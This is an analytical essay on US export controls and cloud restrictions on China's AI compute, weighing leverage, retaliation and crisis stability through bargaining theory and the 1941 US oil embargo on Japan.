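# Cutting off China's access to AI compute: leverage, retaliation and stability

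## What compute access is and how it can be withdrawn

Compute is the computing power that AI developers need to train and run their models. It comes mostly from specialised chips working together in data centres, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply of those chips. Chinese AI companies buy or rent much of their compute from that supply, so Washington can take some of it away. Whether a government should keep the power to cut off a rival's compute, and whether holding that power makes a crisis safer or more dangerous, depends heavily on practical matters. The most important are how quickly a cut-off takes effect and how much compute the target still has afterwards.

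### The supply chain

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, ranks these chips as the most important physical input to AI. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54 to 62 per cent of all spending at the leading AI companies for which figures exist. A project at the leading edge of AI capability needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

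American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips made up over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, with Google's in second place. Neither company makes its own chips; both send their designs to TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan and which makes nearly all the world's AI chips. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

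TSMC has suppliers of its own. The finest patterns on a chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Japanese firms sell other chip-making machines, and the American companies Cadence and Synopsys sell the software engineers use to lay out chip designs. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 this memory accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

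Cloud providers, at the far end of the supply chain, own data centres and rent out time on the chips inside. According to Epoch AI, the leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute this way. Chinese companies also rent compute. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

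China has its own supply chain, centred on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it is small. June 2026 testimony from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year.

### Stock and flow

A country's usable compute is C = K + R, where K is the stock of capacity its companies own and R is the flow of capacity they rent abroad. If a foreign government halts chip sales to China, the imported part of K stops growing but does not shrink, because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have. A halt to rentals sets R to zero, because customers have rented compute only while the provider supplies it and cannot save unused hours for later.

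A country whose stock of AI chips stops growing still loses ground to the rest of the world. According to Epoch AI's figures, the AI computing capacity that chip designers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the world total grows at that pace, a country whose K stays constant will have half its original share after nine months and a quarter of it after eighteen. Old chips also drop out of the most demanding work. For leading designs, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, though such chips stay in wide use after that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international AI institutions, therefore treats continued access to new chip generations as the thing worth withholding, because a company that cannot buy them eventually falls behind. That effect may be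 too slow for a crisis that lasts a few weeks.

### Four points at which a supplier can cut access

Cutting off chip-making machines and design software, the inputs furthest upstream, takes the longest to have an effect. A factory that can no longer buy new machines can keep running its old ones, and a chip already in production does not need the design software again. But the factory loses the ability to expand and improve. The effect can be seen at SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker. According to the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, SMIC's most advanced process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, and its share of usable chips is reportedly about a third of TSMC's.

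Buyers can prepare for such a cut-off. Chinese entities imported $30.9 billion of chip-making equipment in 2024, two-thirds of it from Japan and the Netherlands. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* describes these purchases as deliberate stockpiling. Restoring access also does not fully undo a cut-off. A government can restore licences in a day, but by then the customer may have switched to a domestic supplier such as Naura, which has been taking business from American toolmakers.

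A ban on finished chips or their components stops new shipments at once, but the target keeps what has already been delivered. Here too, warning helps the target by giving it time to stockpile. According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American controls closed that market. Huawei stockpiled memory and unfinished chips ahead of earlier controls, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

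Smuggling adds to China's stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total near two million. A later ban on sales could not remove chips already in China. A ban is easy to lift, at least on paper, because the seller can resume deliveries if the buyer still wants them.

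Access to rented computing can end within hours. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud providers already meter each customer's use for billing and can in principle revoke access in real time. The customer keeps its data and any finished models it has copied elsewhere, but it can then run those models only on machines it owns.

In June 2026 the US government stopped a remotely delivered service in an evening and restored it within three weeks, although the episode concerned access to AI models, not chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The company disabled both that evening, Fortune (2026) reported. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it could not quickly separate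 foreign users from American ones. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. But Anthropic is an American company and was under a direct order. The operator of a data centre in Indonesia with a Chinese tenant on a contract for several years has less reason to act quickly, and the law may allow it time. The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing, for example, gave data centres with existing Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence.

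The last point at which access could be withdrawn is inside the chip. A switch that let the maker or a government disable chips remotely would make sold hardware as revocable as rented computing time. Whether a disabled chip could be made to work again would depend on the design. Tang and Tran note that Nvidia has software that can detect which country some of its newest chips are in, but that the company says this is not a "kill switch".

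Chinese companies have less need to rent chips if they can easily buy them, and if rentals stop, demand shifts to any chips still on sale or on the grey market. Tan therefore argues that a threat to refuse chip licences is stronger once the rival cannot rent the same chips elsewhere.

### How a US export control works

An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries or users. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS assigns classification numbers to controlled items. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090, and the computers that contain them mainly under 4A090.

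The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. A company needs a licence to send a chip above the TPP threshold to a controlled destination. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses almost every application, while "case-by-case review" leaves room for approval. BIS can open or close a trade by changing the review policy without changing the list of controlled items, as it did in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200, a chip somewhat below the company's best.

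Controls can also target the recipient. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American items only under licence. BIS can act even faster against a single trade by sending a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a given export now needs a licence. The June order to Anthropic took this form, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes, and required no public rule-making first.

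The US foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad if American technology, software or equipment went into making them in specified ways. Almost every advanced chip factory relies on such inputs, so TSMC in Taiwan may need a US licence to sell a chip that never enters the United States. For machines made in the Netherlands and Japan, the United States has relied heavily on those countries' governments to impose their own controls.

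Export controls are harder to enforce once a chip has been sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the controls depend on being able to check who is using a chip and where, but provide no way to do so. Renting access to chips has been the other gap, because the chips never move. BIS could set conditions on remote users when it licensed a chip for export, but a sale to an American company for a data centre in the United States is not an export, as Tan explains.

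### Lasting denial and withheld denial

Controls of this kind can serve two aims, which people often confuse. Lasting denial keeps compute from a rival year after year to slow it down. Withheld denial lets the rival have compute but keeps the ability to cut it off as a threat. The two aims call for opposite trade policies, because the threat is weak against a rival that already lacks compute and has little more to lose. Letting the rival buy freely gives it much more to lose, but also lets it build up a stock of chips that a later cutoff would not take away.

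Rented computing eases that second difficulty, because it leaves the customer with no stock of chips. Tan presents restraint over cloud access as a way to keep the restriction in reserve, since Washington could impose it quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening but "can pull this lever only once". The June episode suggests why it might work only once, because restoring access did not fully restore confidence in it. The government reversed its order in days, yet Woodward and Rogoyski cite it as a reason for other countries to secure AI capability that nobody can revoke. Tan also suggests that the United States may have deliberately left cloud rentals unrestricted to preserve leverage and to see what Chinese companies were doing. That is possible, but a bill to restrict rentals had stalled in the Senate and industry opposed its successor, so deadlock explains the inaction about as well.

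Both aims assume that chips remain hard to replace. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) casts doubt on this, citing smuggling and the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress through more efficient methods. But evidence from inside China suggests that, for now, chips are hard to replace. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after visits to several Chinese AI companies, reports that compute shortages are holding them back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese industry.

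How long this lasts matters to either aim. As the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) describes the disagreement, denying chips could greatly limit how much AI China can run if decisive advances in AI come soon, but if they take ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then. Tang and Tran find it unclear whether Washington aims to cap Chinese capability, slow it or only shape the conditions in which it grows.

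### US policy from October 2022 to November 2026

The main steps show both aims at work:

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, but left cloud rental of the same chips alone, a gap that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the following year.
- July and September 2023: Japan and then the Netherlands brought in controls on advanced chip-making machines, by the dates in KubeDojo's *The Chip War*.
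- October 2023: BIS tightened the chip controls.
- December 2024: a further round extended them to high-bandwidth memory.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world.
- April 2025: the Trump administration extended the controls to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
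- Later in 2025: Washington extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese firms, Beijing restricted rare earths, and the two suspended these measures in a one-year truce.
- January 2026: BIS opened H200 sales to China to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS restricted the supply of chips to data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

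The AI Diffusion Rule, which never took full effect, was the most ambitious attempt to cut China off from AI chips long term, and it relied on limiting other countries' imports. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, could import chips almost freely. China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, got quotas, so that there would be fewer spare chips to divert to China.

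Each country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 each. The quota could double for a country that aligned its own controls with Washington's, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). BIS set the quota in TPP, so it covered fewer chips of each new generation. By CSIS's conversion, it covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of the later GB300s. Companies could exceed the quota with special authorisation, on strict security terms.

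CSIS expected the middle tier to resent this, because governments that had accepted American controls aimed at China would see that Washington could use the same power against them. Some might work together on AI systems that did not depend on American goodwill. Malaysia stood to lose the most, since it was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, with ByteDance among its largest tenants.

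## The argument from mutual distrust and the objections to it

The case for keeping a cut-off in reserve starts from two governments that do not believe each other's assurances about AI. Control over chips gives Washington leverage, which is the ability to change a rival's behaviour by threatening a loss that the rival cannot cheaply avoid. The argument for holding on to it goes like this:

1. Neither side can see what the other's AI is for, because the same chips and models serve civilian and military ends.
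2. Neither side can bind itself by a promise, because no authority above them both would enforce it.
3. Each side therefore wants a response to the other's conduct that stops short of force.
4. Cutting off compute is such a response.
5. So a government that has the power to cut off compute should keep it.

This is a reconstruction. No single author defends all five steps, and some people who accept the early ones reject the conclusion.

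### Who holds each step

The evidence that outsiders cannot tell what AI is for comes mostly from Americans writing about China. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, describes a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. Military units request everything from drone swarms to systems that advise commanders, and the documents repeatedly name DeepSeek, whose commercial models were trained on American chips. Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, adds in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023) that Beijing can require any company to serve the military and to do so in secret. BIS has reportedly had as few as two officers in China to check how buyers use American goods. Pottinger wants officials to assume that China will break end-use agreements whenever it can. Neither paper addresses whether Beijing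 finds it just as hard to tell what American AI is for. It probably does, but that half of the argument's first step is an inference.

Talking does not solve the problem, for a reason the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys value that a settlement could have divided. Part of his answer is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may exaggerate to win concessions or conceal to preserve a surprise. In his model, an announcement that involves no sacrifice or risk has no effect, because every government would say whatever earned it the mildest treatment, and the listener knows this. In July 1914 German leaders dismissed Russian warnings as bluster for this reason. A government can just as easily give a false assurance that a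 data centre serves only civilian customers.

A separate obstacle is the commitment problem, in which two sides would both gain from a promise but neither can trust the other to keep it later. In Fearon's account, states that understand each other's motives perfectly still cannot settle, because one of them will have an incentive to break the deal once its position improves. Inspectors in data centres could therefore weaken the first step of the argument without affecting the second. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to AI and puts more weight on commitment problems. Its conclusion, however, concerns the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI, and cutting off compute would be only one possible response to that risk.

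Pottinger comes closest to holding the last three steps. Writing about Taiwan, he considers military strength necessary but no longer sufficient to deter a Chinese attack, and he wants to add economic deterrence. He would let China import most finished chips, except those for weapons, supercomputers and surveillance, while restricting the tools and components it needs to make its own. China would then still rely on imported chips and would have to weigh losing them in a war. Lasting restrictions on chip-making equipment would thus preserve the threat of cutting off chips.

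Bresnick agrees with much of this analysis but recommends a different policy. He thinks continued sales cannot keep China dependent, because Beijing is building a domestic industry while it buys American chips. He would therefore restrict chip sales now, to give the American military more time.

### Why one country can cut off another

The fourth step requires explaining how a supplier gains such power in a global market. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to grow lopsided, whereas many scholars had expected economic ties to make countries depend on each other more or less equally. New users connect to the hubs that already have the most connections, and many services become more valuable as more people use them. Traffic therefore passes through a few hubs, most of them in the United States and other rich democracies.

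A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either one also requires suitable domestic institutions. The United States could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, when its European allies agreed, because the Treasury had an office and laws for the purpose. On the internet, American agencies could collect enormous amounts of information, but no American institution could require technology companies to cut other countries off.

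AI chips seem to meet both conditions for a chokepoint. Production runs through very few companies, and the licensing system and the foreign direct product rule let Washington reach those abroad. Farrell and Newman also note that such power fails in the oil market, which has too many sellers to offer a single point of control. A cut-off of compute will work only as long as a few companies within Washington's reach dominate the chip market, as SWIFT dominates messaging between banks.

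The panopticon effect complicates the argument from distrust. Tan suggested that cloud rentals may let Washington see what Chinese companies are doing. A cut-off would end that visibility just when Washington most wanted it.

### Distrust gives the target a reason to leave

If Beijing's promises about AI are unreliable, so is Washington's willingness to keep selling chips. A Chinese official could accept the first four steps and conclude that China should depend on American compute as little as possible. In a 2020 address that Pottinger quotes, Xi Jinping called for making foreign production chains more dependent on China, as a "countermeasure and deterrent capability" against anyone who cut supply. According to Bresnick, Beijing has told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. He argues that pausing American controls does not change this policy, because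 China knows Washington could restore them at any time.

An invented example shows when independence is worth paying for. Suppose a cut-off would cost the target $60 billion. A domestic reserve of chips and chip-making capacity would cost $6 billion a year and would avoid $40 billion of that loss. If the chance of a cut-off in any year is *p*, the reserve saves an expected $40 billion × *p* a year. It pays for itself when

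40*p* > 6, or *p* > 0.15.

If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 10 per cent, the target would spend $6 billion on the reserve to save an expected $4 billion. At 20 per cent, the expected saving rises to $8 billion, so the target should build the reserve. A cut-off would then cost it $20 billion, and the supplier's leverage would fall from $60 billion to $20 billion.

The supplier can affect this calculation. A cut-off, or even a public threat of one, raises the target's estimate of *p*. Restrictions on chip-making tools, of the kind Pottinger proposes, make the reserve more expensive. If it cost $12 billion a year, the target would build it only if *p* exceeded 30 per cent. But the example understates the target's reasons to build, because it treats the reserve purely as insurance. A chip industry also earns money and supplies the army, so a government may want one even if it thinks a cut-off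 unlikely.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) credits the economist Albert Hirschman with the idea that a country's dependence on a trading partner is determined by how well it could replace that partner, as buyer and as seller, if trade stopped. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) build a formal model in which the target of coercion prepares for that loss.

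Their model has one dominant country, the hegemon, which supplies an input that other countries' firms use. The main example is financial services, which work better the more widely firms around the world use them. Each of the other countries also has a home alternative, which improves as its own firms use it. Events unfold in three stages:

- Every government sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms, and cannot change them later.
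- The hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: meet a demand or lose the input.
- The firms produce with whatever inputs they still have.

Let *V* be what a firm earns if it accepts the offer, before any payment to the hegemon, and let *V*₀ be what it earns if it refuses and loses the input. If the hegemon demands a payment *T*, the firm accepts only when

*V* − *T* ≥ *V*₀.

The hegemon's power over the foreign firm is the gap between *V* and *V*₀, the amount the firm would earn by refusing the hegemon's demands. The hegemon can widen this gap by making its own input more useful or by making the home alternative worse. It demands the whole gap, which leaves the firm with *V*₀.

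Other governments anticipate that their firms will keep only *V*₀, so they want it to be as high as possible. Each use of the hegemon's input lowers *V*₀ by taking business from the home alternative. In the basic model, each country's best policy is to bar its firms from using the hegemon's input. The hegemon then has no power left, and every country is worse off than if no country had been able to coerce the others. Clayton and colleagues call this outcome extreme. In their general model, countries tend to move away from what the hegemon controls, but not necessarily completely.

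The hegemon can do better by limiting its own coercion. It could commit in advance to take only a fixed share μ of *V*, so that *T* = μ*V*. If μ is small enough, the other countries keep part of the benefit from the input and go on using it. The hegemon then collects a modest payment instead of nothing, and the others are better off too. Clayton and colleagues interpret international institutions partly as commitments of this kind, since a dominant country may gain from rules that bind only itself. Similarly, in the invented example, a supplier that could hold the perceived chance of a cut-off at 10 per cent would keep all $60 billion of its leverage, because the target would not build the reserve.

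This is a serious difficulty for the argument from distrust, because the hegemon's restraint works only if others believe it will last. If Washington can credibly promise to use cut-offs sparingly, then rivals can bind themselves after all, at least on some matters. If it cannot, its leverage will shrink as China prepares. A partial answer is that some promises are easier to check than others. A buyer can see at once whether chips have arrived, while outsiders cannot easily see what a model is for. But a government may still break a promise openly when its interests change.

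The model fits chips imperfectly. It has only one country that can coerce others, so nobody can retaliate. In the basic version, the hegemon also threatens firms one at a time, and each is so small that the hegemon loses nothing by excluding it. But cutting off the whole Chinese market would cost American companies a lot of revenue.

One of its findings, that power rises disproportionately as a supplier approaches complete control, may carry over better. A supplier that controls 95 per cent of an input has much more power than one that controls 85 per cent, because the extra 10 per cent available elsewhere is a workable alternative supply for a medium-sized country. China's demand for chips is much bigger, so it would need a correspondingly bigger alternative. Still, the finding suggests that China could weaken American leverage long before it matched American chip production.

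### A cut-off may provoke force

The target of a cut-off may escalate even if the supplier regards the cut-off as a response short of force. When some in the West proposed excluding Russia from SWIFT after the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev threatened that Russia's economic "and generally any other reaction will be without limits", as Farrell and Newman recount. The head of a large Russian bank said that exclusion would put the countries on the verge of war. By Fearon's reasoning, such statements are weak evidence of Russia's willingness to fight, because a government that wanted to deter a cut-off would make them whether or not it meant to fight.

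The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a fuller theory in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). According to Snyder's summary in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), trade can promote peace or war, depending on what states expect of future trade. A state that expects to keep its supplies has good reason to avoid war, but one that expects to lose them also expects to become weaker, and may prefer to fight while it still can. Copeland's cases include the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941.

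Copeland's measure of dependence includes both the benefit of trade and the pain of adjusting to its loss. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), where he debates the theory with three critics, he gives the example of an economy that grows from 100 to 107 through trade but would fall to 95 if trade stopped. Its dependence is 12, because it would end up worse off than if it had never traded. The same could happen to an AI company that has designed its software and data centres around Nvidia's chips. If it lost access to the chips, it would have to rebuild both while its competitors moved ahead.

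On this theory, the danger comes more from what the target expects than from the power to cut it off. Copeland explains why a leading state might choose to sell to a rising rival. The rival needs the growth that trade brings, and the leading state accepts a relative loss to gain leverage and encourage cooperation. Both have reason to act with restraint, because mistrust can start what he calls a trade-security spiral, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other more afraid of losing trade. This supports holding a cut-off in reserve during calm periods, but it also implies that the threat becomes dangerous once the rival believes that its supplies will stop and that diplomacy cannot restore them.

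How often this happens is less certain. Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power crisis or war between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7 per cent of the relevant cases. Benjamin Fordham, one of the critics whom McAllister and colleagues brought together, objects that the sample omits rivals that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute of 1895–96, so it may understate how often trade restrains states. Patrick Shea asks how far into the future leaders look. Gartzke doubts that Copeland's distinction between past and future trade adds anything, since the prospect of losing trade matters in either case. These objections do not rule out the mechanism, but they make the 86.7 per cent figure a poor guide to the odds of war after a cut-off.

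Fearon's model gives a more exact condition for a dangerous crisis. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by acting first when a confrontation looks likely. Let *f* be state A's chance of winning a war if it attacks first and *s* its chance if it waits and B attacks. Let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B, measured on the same scale as the stakes. A peaceful division that neither side would want to upset by attacking exists only if

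*f* − *s* < *a* + *b*.

The left side is the advantage of striking first, and the right side is the combined costs of fighting. As the advantage grows, fewer settlements are safe, and if it exceeds the costs, none are.

A ban on new chips hardly changes the left-hand side during a crisis, because the target's existing chips keep working. A cut-off that took effect within hours could change it a lot if the target's intelligence analysis or weapons depended on that compute. The target would then have a reason to act before it lost access, and the supplier would have a reason to cut access before the target acted. Rented compute is useful as leverage because it can be cut off quickly, but that speed can also make a crisis less stable.

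Two things limit this danger. A sensible military would avoid running its most important systems on machines that its rival could turn off. Fearon himself doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, and thinks they more often make other disputes harder to settle. Even in July 1914, he notes, leaders became concerned about them only late in the crisis.

### A lever that is losing value

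As China develops its own chips, the American threat to withhold compute weakens. A government that expects to lose its leverage may want to use it while it still matters. Fearon analyses the military version of this problem as preventive war.

In his model, state A's chance of winning a war will rise from *p*₁ now to *p*₂ in the next period and stay there. State B is declining by comparison. A cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more, so B may prefer to fight at once. This happens when

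δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)²,

where *b* is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with the present one. B is most likely to attack when A's power is about to rise sharply, when war is cheap for B and when B cares a lot about the future. Fearon stresses that B need not fear an attack by A. It fears the terms of the peace it would have to accept later.

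A supplier with fading leverage is in B's position. In the invented example, if the target's reserve will be ready in three years, the supplier can threaten a $60 billion loss today but only a $20 billion loss then, so it has good reason to make its most important demands now. The target may also be in B's position. If a cut-off would let the supplier pull far ahead in AI, the target might prefer a confrontation before the gap opened. Powell (2006) shows that the commitment problems in Fearon's article share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A gradual improvement in Chinese chips should therefore be less dangerous than a sudden breakthrough or a sudden loss of access.

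The comparison with preventive war is weak because a war can permanently remove a rising rival's advantage, whereas carrying out a threat to withhold compute uses up the threat. A supplier that only wants concessions gains by demanding them early and would rather not carry out the threat. An early cut-off directly benefits a supplier only if it wants to hold back its rival's AI. The temptation to cut off compute early should therefore be greatest for a government that has not decided between leverage and lasting denial, and Washington has pursued both. Even a supplier that wants only concessions could impose the cut-off if the target refused, because backing down would weaken its later threats.

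Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers did when they gained territory and compensated their rivals. China might similarly slow its chip programme in return for guaranteed supplies. But it would then be giving up its protection against a cut-off and relying on a promise that supplies would continue.

### Retaliation and refusal

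The target may be able to impose a comparable loss on the supplier, for example by withholding rare earths. Bresnick believes China's controls on these minerals frightened the Trump administration into relaxing its technology policy. Retaliation in another market can be as effective as retaliation in chips, because its effect depends on the size of the loss.

A simple formula shows how this affects bargaining. In *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), a country that faces a trade cut-off makes a concession worth

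*x* = ½(*L*ₜ − *L*ₛ),

where *L*ₜ is the political pressure on the target's government during the crisis and *L*ₛ is the pressure on the supplier's. The formula assumes that the two sides split equally what they gain by ending the crisis. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that dollar losses translate directly into political pressure and that retaliation would cost the supplier $20 billion. The target would then concede something worth half of $60 billion minus $20 billion, or $20 billion. If it had already built its reserve, the two losses would be equal and it would concede nothing. The reserve and the retaliation are therefore more effective together than either would be alone.

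Dollar losses do not translate directly into political pressure. The same model includes a social norm against giving in to coercion, which lets the target's supplies fall by some amount before shortages put pressure on its leaders. A government that can rally the public against a foreign threat may hold out through losses that look unbearable in dollar terms. If the supplier's voters are less patient, a smaller loss on its side could make it back down first.

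Rivals have a further reason to refuse. Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that governments are most willing to sanction adversaries, yet adversaries concede the least. A country that expects more disputes with the government sanctioning it worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute and encourage further demands. Allies have less to fear from conceding, so they do it more readily.

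Fearon's work supports the same conclusion. He observes that states often bargain over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because Finnish leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Unlike a demand that China drop a tariff, a demand that it halt the training of a powerful AI model or open its data centres to inspectors would also concern a source of power. So even if a cut-off would do great damage, it may win only minor concessions, while the argument from distrust is mainly about AI programmes that neither side regards as minor.

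### What the cases can test

Full compliance is too strict a test of a cut-off, because few cut-offs produce it. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) takes up the political scientist David Baldwin's view that economic pressure should be judged against the alternatives and against what would have happened without it. By that standard, even a small concession is evidence of leverage if the target would otherwise have made none, while a large concession that the target was about to make anyway counts for little.

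The historical record is also biased. When a threat works, the supplier does not need to carry it out, and the episode may leave little trace. Well-documented cut-offs will therefore include too many failures. They can still help to separate the claims, because the claims predict different things:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A cut-off gives leverage short of force | The target changes its conduct after a threat or a cut-off, without a military response | The target holds out, or the supplier restores access and gains nothing |
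| Distrust drives the target towards independent supply | Spending on substitutes jumps after a cut-off and stays high after access returns | Spending follows its earlier trend, or falls back when access returns |
| A supplier keeps its leverage by limiting its own coercion | Targets keep buying from a supplier that has bound itself, and invest less in substitutes | Targets build substitutes just as quickly whatever the supplier does |
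| A cut-off may provoke force | Military action follows when leaders expect a lasting loss of supply | Targets endure severe and lasting losses without military action |
| Fading leverage tempts the supplier to act early | The supplier makes demands or stops sales as substitutes approach, and officials speak of a closing window | The supplier waits, or sells more freely, as substitutes approach |
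| Retaliation reduces leverage | The supplier eases its controls after the target withholds something valuable | The supplier keeps its controls despite comparable losses |
| Adversaries concede less than allies | Under similar losses, allies give way sooner or on larger matters | Adversaries make large concessions on security |

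## Oil, gas and satellite navigation: earlier cut-offs outside computing

No cut-off of compute has led to war so far, so the evidence that one might do so comes from cut-offs of other goods. The most important case is the US oil embargo on Japan, which began in the summer of 1941, four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Oil for Japan, 1941

Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which opposed its expansion in Asia. An Jae-ik (2024), in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지*, a Korean study of how the American embargo came about, cites one estimate of the American share of Japan's total oil demand in 1938 and another of the American share of its oil imports, both above 70 per cent. In the spring of 1941, American naval intelligence and the export control office each studied Japan's oil supply. Both concluded that Japan had stored enough for about two years of war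 and that, if imports stopped, its only option would be to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

Washington had begun with a partial control. From July 1940 exporters needed a licence to sell aviation gasoline of 87 octane or higher. Japan responded by buying ordinary gasoline at about five times the 1939 rate. It also imported aviation fuel blended with ordinary fuel and separated the two at home. Nvidia responded to a threshold in a similar way when it designed the H20 chip to fall below US export-control limits.

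President Roosevelt refused for a long time to go further. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (1941) records that on 24 July 1941 he told the Japanese ambassador, Nomura Kichisaburō, that he had let oil flow for two years because stopping it would have given Japan an incentive or a pretext to move on the Indies. On the same day, by An's account, he told his cabinet that he did not want to strangle Japan yet, but wanted a rope around its neck that he could tighten at any time. This was an almost pure case of withheld denial. Two days later, his government froze Japanese assets in the United States in response to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina.

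Under the freeze, a Japanese buyer needed two permits, one to export the oil and another to release the money to pay for it. The freeze was probably not meant to end all oil sales. On 31 July, in *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, Welles proposed limiting petroleum exports to the amounts of 1935–36 and excluding anything usable for aviation fuel, and Roosevelt approved. The next day Welles revoked the existing licences by telegram, in *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs* (1941), and ten days later the State Department issued some new ones. *The Treasury Department to the Department of State* (1941) also allowed for oil that had an export licence.

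But Japan could not pay for the oil. A committee dominated by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, controlled Japan's frozen money and did not act on Japanese requests to release it. By 16 August Japan had applied to buy $2.1 million worth of oil and held export licences for $180,000 of it, but the committee would not release the money even for the licensed oil.

Historians disagree about who intended this. Irvine Anderson blamed a bureaucratic tangle, while Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson for imposing an embargo on his own authority. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* also emphasises Acheson's role, noting that he had the committee largely to himself while Roosevelt was at sea and the Secretary of State was on holiday. One objection is that Roosevelt had agreed to let the committee set policy day by day, and that Welles had told it to leave applications unanswered for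 the first week. When Nomura protested on 28 August, Roosevelt replied that Japan could buy oil within its quota, but did nothing to make that possible. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate, the product of a policy that began soon after the First World War.

The documents fit An's view best. Roosevelt approved a quota in July, knew by late August that no oil was moving, and did not intervene. Officials had turned a limited cut-off into a total one by the way they administered it. The June 2026 order to Anthropic similarly ended up cutting off American users as well as foreign ones.

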